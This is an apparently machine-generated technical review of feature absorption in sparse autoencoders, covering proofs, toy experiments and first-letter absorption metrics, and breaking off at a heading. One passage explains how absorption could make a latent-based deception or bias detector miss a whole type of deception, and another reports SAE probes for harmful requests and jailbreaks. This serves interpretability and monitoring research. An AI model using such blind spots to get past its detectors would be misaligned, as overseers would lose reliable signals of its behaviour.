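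The language model is the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the dictionary. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence for "short" because it consists of firing patterns, which don't show how much of the "female" direction the "Lily" latent includes, or whether the model uses that direction when it processes the name.

### Absorption or splitting?

Absorption and splitting differ partly in degree, and there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other. A latent for female words that doesn't fire on two names has gaps. If it fired on no names at all, only on words like "she" and "girl", it would be more natural to say that the concept had split into names and other words.

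Chanin and colleagues use an F1 threshold in their probe test to distinguish feature splitting from feature absorption. The threshold is a practical choice, and changing it could change how a latent that covers a moderately large group of words is classified.

### Absorption without a parent and child

Feature composition can produce a decoder direction similar to an absorbing latent's. A "red triangle" latent adds the directions for "red" and "triangle", just as the "short" latent adds those for "short" and "starts with S". But a triangle need not be red, whereas "short" always starts with S.

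Real cases can fall between these two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied first-letter features in 36 SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Latent 2108 absorbed 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR".

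Latent 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token. Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S, and the rest include "isStatic" and "RestController". It therefore isn't a child of "starts with S", even though it supplies the "starts with S" direction when the two overlap.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Their main evidence is that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found fired mostly on tokens where the corresponding letter latent also fired. This is partly true by construction, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires on tokens that the letter latent misses. A more informative result is that, in the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired didn't start with the letter. Many of these latents respond to a word and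 its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", which don't all start with the same letter.

A strict parent–child relation is therefore the clearest setting for absorption, but absorption also occurs without one, which makes it less useful as a clue to hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use absorption to discover which features are parents and children, but such a search would also return pairs like "starts with S" and "st".

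### When nothing fills the gap

A latent can also produce an ordinary false negative, where it fails to fire and no other latent supplies the missing direction. Zhang and colleagues found many of these in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, where the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter, and no other latent supplied its direction.

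Low recall alone is poor evidence of absorption. Across all 36 dictionaries, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed, though the share was between 50% and 71% in the wider TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 80 or less.

Sometimes the language model itself causes the gaps. The latents for B and M missed many Indonesian verbs that start with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". Even among the verbs whose first letter the probe identified correctly, absorption explained only 1 of 84 misses for "ber-" and 6 of 243 for "meN-". Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the model encoding the first letters of these verbs weakly. If so, a letter latent that doesn't fire on them may be representing the model accurately.

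A poor label can also create gaps that have nothing to do with absorption, because a gap is defined relative to a description of the latent. Most of the letter latents in this study responded to a letter *near* the start of a token. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Only 5% of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter had a latent that closely matched "starts with" that letter. Mislabeling isn't a serious worry for "short", which begins with S.

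### Detectors that miss cases

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. This works well for finding false positives but poorly for finding gaps. The strongest examples for latent 6510 would all be words that start with S, and nothing about them would suggest that the latent doesn't fire on "short".

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often this happens. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 text samples on which the latent fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which it fired. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

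Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. Flaws in the new texts therefore do not explain the failures.

Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, but they don't estimate how many of the 82 latents it affects. Their test could also miss absorption. If a female-words latent has a gap at "Lily", its examples won't include "Lily", and the gap will lower its score only if the language model uses that name in a new text.

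Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about detectors for behaviors such as bias or deception. If a latent fires on most deceptive text, but a separate latent for one type of deception has absorbed the general direction, a detector based on the general latent would miss that type every time. More test data would reveal the problem only if it included that type. This example is hypothetical, since the detailed evidence for absorption comes mainly from spelling.

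Adding the absorbing latents to the detector could fill the gaps, but there may be many of them. In a TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Some would also cause false alarms. For example, adding latent 2108 to a detector for S would make it fire on "RestController".

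Allowing more latents to fire wouldn't easily fix an existing TopK SAE either. When only a more specific latent fired, the general latent often had a positive value that wasn't among the k largest. But in dictionaries with k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so hundreds or thousands of other latents would have to fire first. If labeled examples are available, a linear probe is usually easier. No Gemma Scope dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested had first-letter latents that matched the probe's F1 score.

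Gaps could also interfere with attempts to change a model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give the wrong first letter by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such failures, because turning off a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, and the absorbing latent continues to supply the true letter. They don't report how many of the failures absorption caused.

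### Circuits with missing parts

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for some behavior of a model. Researchers hope that circuits made of latents will be small enough to understand, but absorption makes them larger. A description of how the model names first letters would need the "starts with S" latent, the "short" latent, and every other latent that has absorbed the letter for a word or group of words. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adds that several latents often fill a single gap together.

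The choice of examples can hide the problem. A circuit built from prompts about "snake" and "silver" may contain only the general latent and fail on "short".

But a circuit can fail this way without absorption. *How do SAE circuits fail* looks at 5,000 prompts that ask for the first letter of words starting with E. On average, two latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary were by far the most important. But in about 20% of the prompts, a different latent was the most important, and a circuit built from those two would have left it out.

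If absorption were the cause, these other latents should carry the same "starts with E" direction as the main ones. Only 6% of them had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main latent, compared with nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary. Most of the failures therefore don't look like ordinary absorption. The post suggests that they could involve backup latents, which help the model answer "E" when the main latents don't, but doesn't test this.

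### Negative results on practical tasks

Absorption is one possible explanation for why SAEs have disappointed on some practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and said they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on types of jailbreak it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that used a single latent was much worse. Classifiers that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts, but less well on new ones.

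Smith and colleagues mention absorption as one of several general flaws in SAEs, and they welcome Matryoshka SAEs as progress against it. They don't name it as the cause of their results. They suggest four possible causes, and guess that several of them contributed:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
- The SAEs may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly.
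- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The latents may represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as they represent the real signal.

Absorption could be one reason some latents aren't clean, though Smith and colleagues don't make that connection. Another plausible reason is that the SAE is missing some feature directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known, while explaining 71% of the variance.

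Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which combine the contributions of all the active latents. On new types of prompts, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some useful information. Absorption doesn't cause this kind of loss, because the reconstruction still contains the parent's direction, whichever latent supplies it.

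## Why training for sparsity produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss for one parent feature and one child feature. They then trained small SAEs on artificial data to see whether absorption appeared.

### The cost of a parent and a child

Let f₁ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and f₂ the direction of its child, "short". Both directions have length one, and they are at right angles. Since the child never appears without its parent, an activation contains f₁ + f₂ (with probability p₁₁), f₁ alone (with probability p₁₀), or neither. A feature always has strength one when present.

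The SAE has one latent for each feature and no offsets. A number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

With δ = 0, the latents match the true features. With δ = 1, absorption is complete.

A latent's value is the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. When only the parent is present, the parent's latent has the value 1 and the child's latent has the value 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. When both features are present, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is then

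(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ. But the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' values, does depend on δ. It comes to 1 for the parent alone and 2 − δ for both features together, so on average

expected L1 = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Suppose 5% of inputs contain both features and 20% contain only the parent. Without absorption, the expected L1 is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. With full absorption, it is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so even a tiny L1 penalty makes the total loss lower with absorption.

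SAEs with an L1 penalty usually fix the length of every decoder direction at one, so absorption reduces the L1 by less than it otherwise would. Because the child's decoder direction can't get longer as δ increases, its latent has to fire more strongly, with a value of √(1 + δ²). For an input with both features, the total L1 becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. In the example, absorption lowers the expected L1 from 0.30 to 0.27 instead of 0.25.

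The proof compares only dictionaries that fit the table above, but full absorption also has the lowest L1 of any dictionary that reconstructs these inputs exactly with decoder directions of length one. With such directions, latents whose values add up to s can't produce a vector longer than s. Reconstructing f₁ therefore requires an L1 of at least 1, and reconstructing f₁ + f₂ requires at least √2, which is its length. Full absorption achieves both minimums.

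Feature composition reduces latent activity in the same way. But two unrelated features produce three kinds of input, since either can appear alone or both can appear together, and representing each kind with its own latent takes three latents. A parent and child produce only two kinds, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so absorption reduces activity without a wider dictionary.

### Four features in 50 dimensions

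The proof doesn't show that training finds this solution. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then let one of the rarer features appear only when the common one was present, but kept its overall frequency at 5%, so the frequencies matched those in the example above. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder direction became a combination of both features. The latents for the two unrelated features remained correct. In one such run, the child's latent had a value of 1.42 when both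 features were present, very close to the calculated value of √2.

These experiments differed only in how the two features were related, so they are good evidence that hierarchy causes absorption. But their setup is much easier for a sparse autoencoder than a real language model is. The features' directions don't overlap, the autoencoder has a latent for each feature, and each feature is always equally strong when present.

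### Partial absorption

Features in real models probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary around 1, absorption became partial. The table shows four example inputs.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Value of parent's latent | Value of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
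| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent fires almost equally strongly in the last three rows, so it adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction in each. The parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the child's latent adds slightly too much. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess, because its value can't be negative, so it doesn't fire.

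The parent's latent therefore no longer measures how strongly the parent is present. It fires at 1.00 in the first row and 0.22 in the second, although the parent's strength is the same in both. A researcher who sets a threshold of 0.5 to filter out noise would miss the parent on every input in the table that also contains the child.

In the theory of Peng and colleagues, the parent keeps its own latent because the child is sometimes the stronger of the two. In the case above, the child was stronger whenever the parent's strength fell below 1, and the parent's latent survived, but with gaps. Variation in strength therefore doesn't protect the parent's latent in every kind of SAE. This doesn't refute their theorems, which concern SAEs that use a fixed number of latents at a time and have no L1 penalty.

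### Children that sometimes appear alone

The word "short" always starts with S, but many related concepts only usually occur together. Suppose the child appears without its parent with probability p₀₁. On those inputs, the child's latent adds δf₁ to the reconstruction even though the parent is absent, which causes an error of δ². Averaged over all inputs, absorption now adds p₀₁δ² to the error and takes λp₁₁δ off the penalty. For the weights in the proof, the best compromise is

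δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁)

or δ = 1 if this number is greater than 1. Exceptions therefore limit absorption but don't prevent it, and a stronger penalty increases it.

Chanin and colleagues tested a child feature that appeared with its parent 95% of the time. When both were present, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1.00. In a similar experiment, the parent's latent fired weakly on inputs with both features when the penalty coefficient was 0.005, and didn't fire at all when it was 0.02. With the larger penalty, the SAE also reconstructed the child badly when it appeared alone, as roughly half child and half parent. Such inputs were rare, so these errors added little to the average loss.

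### Overlapping directions and offsets

The proof also assumes that the parent and child directions are perpendicular. This is natural if f₂ stands for what the child adds to its parent, because Park and colleagues found that this difference is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. But the argument works for any two different directions, because some encoder directions still respond to one feature but not the other, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. If c is the cosine similarity between the features and decoder directions have length one, full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty on an input with both features from 2 to √(2 + 2c). The reduction shrinks as the directions become more similar and reaches zero only when they are identical.

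If there are more features than dimensions, no encoder can separate all of them perfectly. Absorption still appeared in an experiment with ten features in nine dimensions.

The last simplification is that the SAE has no offsets. Adding offsets doesn't raise the loss of the absorption solution, since an SAE can set them to zero, but it might lower the loss of some other solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, includes an offset in the decoder, fixes the length of decoder directions at one, and allows any weights. His analysis assumes an ideal encoder that finds the best code for every input, which a real SAE's encoder may not do.

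According to Dorrell, if no small change to a dictionary would lower the loss, then no latent in it fires only when another latent fires. The dictionary researchers hope for doesn't meet this condition, because its "short" latent fires only when its "starts with S" latent does.

The rule follows from a more general condition on pairs of latents. We rescale the child's latent so that its mean is 0 and its value when silent is −1. Some weighted average of its rescaled values over the inputs where the parent's latent is silent must then equal −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. If the child's latent is silent on all of these inputs, every value is −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two decoder directions must be identical. The two latents then couldn't represent a parent and child separately.

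Absorption satisfies the condition because the child's latent fires when the parent's does not. Splitting a concept into separate categories can also satisfy it. Dorrell's result therefore rules out the intended dictionary but doesn't determine which distortion replaces it. The rule also requires that the child never appears without the parent. If it sometimes does, the rescaled values are no longer all −1, and separate latents for parent and child may be stable.

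*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) constructs absorption in another way. It starts with a latent that fires for several narrower concepts. Scaling down the latent's encoder direction weakens its response to all of them until one response falls below the firing threshold, and a new latent then covers that concept. This shows that an encoder can produce absorption, but not that training tends to. If absorption in trained autoencoders does happen this way, the general latent should first stop firing for the concepts it responds to most weakly.

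Dorrell also considers dictionaries of unlimited width. With an L1 penalty, the best such dictionary keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction has its own latent. Peng and colleagues instead predict that general latents return once a dictionary is wide enough. The two results assume different kinds of sparsity. An L1 penalty always rewards lower activity, whereas Peng and colleagues assume the SAE can use as many latents at a time as there are features present.

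### Trained SAEs may not reach the optimum

These proofs describe the best possible dictionaries, and training may not find them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested this using SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. There were 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. The features formed 128 pairs, and the share of pairs with a strict parent–child relation ranged from none to all.

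In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent combined a parent and child closely enough to count as a merger. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in the first 200 runs, but the share of latents active was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Most features had no latent pointing closely in their direction.

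This shows that a proof about two features can fail to predict what happens with hundreds of overlapping ones. It doesn't show that sparsity is harmless, since an SAE that has learned neither the parent nor the child can't absorb one into the other. The evidence that absorption occurs in language models comes from experiments like the one on "short", and the proofs explain why an SAE that has learned roughly the right features would then distort them.

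### SAEs without a sparsity penalty

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption can still improve their reconstruction of the input. If one latent represents both parent and child, the SAE can use another latent for something else.

Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE on 12 features. Ten were independent and each appeared in 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, which appeared in 40% of inputs, and its child, which appeared in 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE could use two latents per input on average, and learned the same pattern of absorption as the SAEs with an L1 penalty.

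Two latents were slightly too few for this data. An average input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features. With full absorption, the child's latent replaces the parent's whenever both features are present, so the SAE needs only 1.90 latents on average. The experiment shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but not whether it would persist with a slightly larger k. In this toy setting, once k is large enough for every feature, absorption can't improve the reconstruction. But an SAE for a language model never reconstructs its input perfectly, so a latent freed by absorption can probably always be used to reduce the error.

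### Tied weights

In all of these toy experiments, absorption makes the encoder and decoder differ. The parent's encoder direction contains a −δf₂ term that its decoder direction lacks, and the child's decoder direction contains a δf₁ term that its encoder direction lacks. An obvious remedy is to *tie* the weights, using the same direction to encode and decode. Among the dictionaries in the proof, only the one with δ = 0 has tied weights.

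On toy data with an L1 penalty, an SAE with tied weights recovered the true features, both with four separate features and with ten features in nine dimensions. In the second case, the reconstruction was no longer perfect, because an encoder that matches the decoder can't correct for the overlap between features.

Tied weights don't prevent absorption in a TopK SAE whose k is too small. Suppose k = 1 and the two latents have the directions f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. When only the parent is present, their values are 1 and 0.71, so the SAE keeps the first, which is the parent's latent. When both features are present, the values are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the second. Both reconstructions are exact, yet the parent's latent never fires when the child is present. The child doesn't lower that latent's value, but TopK keeps only the larger of the two.

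### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a low L0 distorts dictionaries even when no feature implies another. They proved that the true features are not a local optimum for a tied TopK SAE without offsets if some inputs contain more than k features.

Suppose an input contains features i and j, but the SAE has room only for latent i. If latent i turns slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε, it represents a little of the missing feature, which reduces the squared error by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On inputs where the change does harm, the error grows only in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain is larger than the harm, so training moves latent i away from the true feature.

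Their worked example happens to be a strict hierarchy. The parent appears alone in 40% of inputs and with its child in another 40%, and only one latent may fire. The true features give an average squared error of 0.40. If the parent's latent points along a mixture of 60% parent and 40% child, the error falls to 0.154. Here the parent's latent takes on part of the child's direction, so this isn't absorption. The tied dictionary with directions f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 does absorb the parent, and it reconstructs these inputs with no error.

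Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained BatchTopK SAEs on five features that each appeared in 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned the true features, but with an L0 of 1.8, it mixed some of the correlated feature into the latents for the other four, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. The SAE mixed in a negative amount when the correlation was negative, and none when there was no correlation.

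The proof doesn't fully explain these results. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features compete for too few latents, whether or not they are correlated. The mismatch may arise because the proof leaves out offsets. An SAE with an offset can represent the average input without using any latents, so its latents need to represent only how features vary together.

A larger experiment used 50 features with varied correlations, of which 11 were present on average. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. When the L0 was gradually changed to 11 during training, an SAE that started at 20 recovered fully, but one that started at 2 did not.

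Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, but this can lead them to reject the correct dictionary. In this experiment, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5, while a dictionary of the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a form of feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had described in dictionaries that are too narrow. In hedging, a latent includes parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. This lowers the reconstruction error, whereas the absorption in the δ proof leaves the error unchanged and lowers the L1 penalty. Hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, but widening a dictionary to reduce it may increase absorption.

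Nobody knows how many features are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign that L0 is wrong. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions should be more similar. In the toy data, the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. In BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes on the latents also worked best around that L0. Most openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the Gemma Scope dictionary with the "short" latent.

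This is better evidence that some L0 values are too low than that 200 is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the similarity often barely changes over a wide range of L0, and they suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The spelling experiments also suggest a lower value. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in earlier layers and 50 to 100 in later ones, though the best value varied by letter.

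### When the parent replaces its children

Zhang derived a formula for how strong the sparsity penalty must be to cause absorption in the other sense, where the parent keeps its latent and the children lose theirs.

Let v be the parent's direction, with length one. Each child's vector is v + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is a direction of length one that belongs to that child alone. These directions are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ from their parent. If k children are present at once, the activation is

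x = kv + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs x exactly using k latents, so its loss is λk. A dictionary with a single latent for the parent reconstructs only kv. It misses k perpendicular pieces of length α, so its loss is α²k + λ. The single parent latent is therefore at least as good when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which means

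λ ≥ λc = α²k / (k − 1)

For example, if three children are present and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. With λ = 0.3, the three child latents have a loss of 0.90 and the parent latent has a loss of 1.05, so the child latents are better. With λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so the parent latent is better.

Under the formula, the parent's latent can have a lower loss than the children's latents only when at least two children are present at once. With one child, the child's latent has a loss of λ and the parent's latent has a higher loss of λ + α². Only one child is present when the token is "short", since a token can't be both "short" and "snake". The formula therefore doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

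Researchers want a third dictionary, with one latent for v and another for each rᵢ. It also reconstructs x exactly, but it needs k + 1 active latents, so its loss is always λ higher than that of the dictionary with one latent per child. Zhang also considers combining the parent's latent with latents for only some of the children's own directions. No such mixture has a lower loss than both of the first two dictionaries at the same λ.

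To test the formula, Zhang generated artificial activations for 30 combinations of family size and α, with each child present 30% of the time. For each combination, Zhang found the penalty at which using the parent latent gave a lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two children. The formula's prediction was never off by more than 5.3%. However, Zhang didn't train any SAEs for this test and only calculated the losses of the same two dictionaries that the formula compares, so the result mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for inputs with different numbers of children.

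Zhang also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch between children and parent came within one active latent of the prediction. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for what was specific to each child. This is close to the structure researchers want, but it isn't among the options the formula compares. TopK doesn't penalize extra active latents within its limit, so the SAE can keep a parent latent that a penalty on every active latent would discourage.

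## How absorption is measured

In the toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues knew every feature, so they could check which latents had gaps. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so to measure absorption in a real dictionary, researchers choose a concept they can label, train a probe to estimate its direction, and look for inputs on which a latent other than the concept's usual one supplies that direction. In nearly all published measurements, the concept is the first letter of a word.

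### The first-letter test

The original test, which Chanin and colleagues designed, has five steps for each letter of the alphabet:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to detect words that start with the letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probes. Take the best single latent, then add the next one as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
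4. Ask the language model for each token's first letter, and estimate how much removing each latent would lower the score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

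Step 2 prevents an ordinary split from being counted as absorption, because a token reaches step 4 only if every latent in the split is inactive. Step 4 uses integrated gradients, which approximates the effect of removing a latent by using the slope of the model's score as the latent's value rises from zero to its actual level.

The token "short" passes every step. The probe classifies it correctly, and latent 6510, the main latent for S, doesn't fire. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 5.5 larger than any other latent's. If the probe classified 1,000 S tokens correctly and 50 of them passed every step, the absorption rate for S would be 5%. Each token in the vocabulary counts once, however often people use it, so the share of S words that the main latent misses in a typical text could be higher or lower than 5%.

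Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. The cosine threshold is much more lenient, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma 2 2B's. They use it mainly to avoid running ablations on latents clearly unrelated to the letter, so the test depends mostly on the ablation.

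### Rates by width, L0 and layer

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. They found absorption in every dictionary. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It showed no clear pattern by layer, and it varied widely between letters.

"A is for Absorption" also reports results for SAEs trained on early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Both models had SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU, and Llama also had TopK SAEs. Absorption appeared in all of them, so it isn't limited to Gemma or to one type of SAE. There were too few of these SAEs to rank the types.

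A replication by Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, found an average absorption rate of 3.2% in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 with a width of about 16,000. The rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

Raising L0 fixes some of the latents' errors but introduces others. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with a low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fire on words that don't start with their letter, but they miss many that do. With a high L0, they fire on most words that start with their letter, but also on many that don't. A first-letter latent can therefore have a low absorption rate and still be poor.

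### What the test misses

The test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Chanin and colleagues found this limit using activation patching, which replaces the activation at one layer and position to see whether the model's answer depends on it. From about layer 18, the answer no longer depends on the activation at the word's own position, so the test would detect no absorption there even if it occurred.

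Even in earlier layers, the test probably undercounts absorption. It requires every main latent to be inactive, which excludes partial absorption. It also requires one latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. If two latents absorb the feature together, with effects of 3.0 and 2.5, the difference is only 0.5 and the token doesn't count.

The measured absorption rate also depends on how well the model performs the spelling task, because if the model can't name a word's first letter, there is no correct answer for an ablation to disrupt. Dvořák found that the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%.

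The test could also overcount absorption. For "short", Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the effect came from the first-letter direction, but the test doesn't check this for every token. A latent that helps the model spell a word for some other reason could be counted as absorption if it overlapped slightly with the probe direction. They still consider the rate a conservative estimate, and undercounting is the safer error because their aim was to establish that absorption exists.

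### Replacing ablation with projection

*SAEBench* keeps the probe and the main latents but drops the ablation. It instead measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. If latent i fires with value aᵢ, has decoder direction dᵢ, and the probe direction is p, this contribution is

aᵢ (dᵢ · p)

The benchmark compares these contributions with a · p, the amount of the probe direction in the model's original activation a. This comparison works at every layer and needs no spelling prompt, but it shows only which latents represent the first letter, not whether the model uses them.

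Researchers who use the benchmark report two scores. The *full absorption* score either counts a token or doesn't, and it appears to follow a rule from the December 2024 *SAEBench* release. Under that rule, a token counts if the main latents fail to classify it, the probe succeeds, and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection on the probe direction. That latent must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction.

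The *absorption fraction* also measures partial and shared absorption. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total contribution of all other latents that add a positive amount. For each token, the score is

absorption fraction = A / (A + M)

The score is zero if M accounts for the activation's whole projection. The benchmark averages this score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

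The table shows how the scores differ on four invented tokens. The activation's projection on the probe direction is 10 for each token. The "I" in the third row stands for a main latent that fires weakly but still classifies the token correctly.

| Main latents add | Other latents add | Full absorption | Absorption fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nothing | no | 0 |
| 0 | 10, from one latent | yes | 1.0 |
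| 4 (I) | 6, from one latent | no | 0.6 |
| 0 | 10, from five latents equally | no | 1.0 |

The formula for the fraction allows thresholds on how closely a latent must match the probe direction and how much it must contribute, but the benchmark's settings turn them off. Any latent with a positive contribution therefore counts, even if it overlaps with the probe direction only by chance. These chance overlaps don't cancel out, because the score leaves out negative contributions. This could inflate the fraction most at a high L0, where more latents fire. But it can't explain the main trend, since *SAEBench* found less absorption at a high L0.

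The absorption fraction and the full absorption score can disagree sharply. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared SAEs on a version of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights in its main matrices removed. At layer 12 of the residual stream, a Gemma Scope dictionary had an absorption fraction of 0.106 and a full absorption score of 0.102. A dictionary they trained on the reduced model had a higher absorption fraction, 0.355, but a full absorption score of 0.001.

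Gupte and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be because the new dictionary spreads each letter over many latents, so that no single one reaches 40%. The new dictionary averaged 2.4 main latents per letter, compared with 1.2 for the Gemma Scope dictionary. *SAEBench* plots one minus the fraction reported above, so higher is better in its graphs.

### Wider dictionaries and other models

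*SAEBench* includes more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. Absorption increased with width for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones had less data for each latent.

The trend continued in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These included dictionaries for layer 19 of the 2B model, where the ablation test can't be used. Peng and colleagues saw the general latent for "a" return in an embedding model with only 131,072 latents. Width alone therefore doesn't seem to restore general latents in the residual stream, although a larger L0 still might.

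The pattern was different for Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. The benchmark's developers suspect that small models represent spelling too weakly for the test to work well.

A poor dictionary can also get a good absorption score. In the first release of *SAEBench*, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types, but they had the most after the developers improved the training method. The developers attribute the earlier result to dead latents, which can't absorb anything because they never fire.

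### A test with known features

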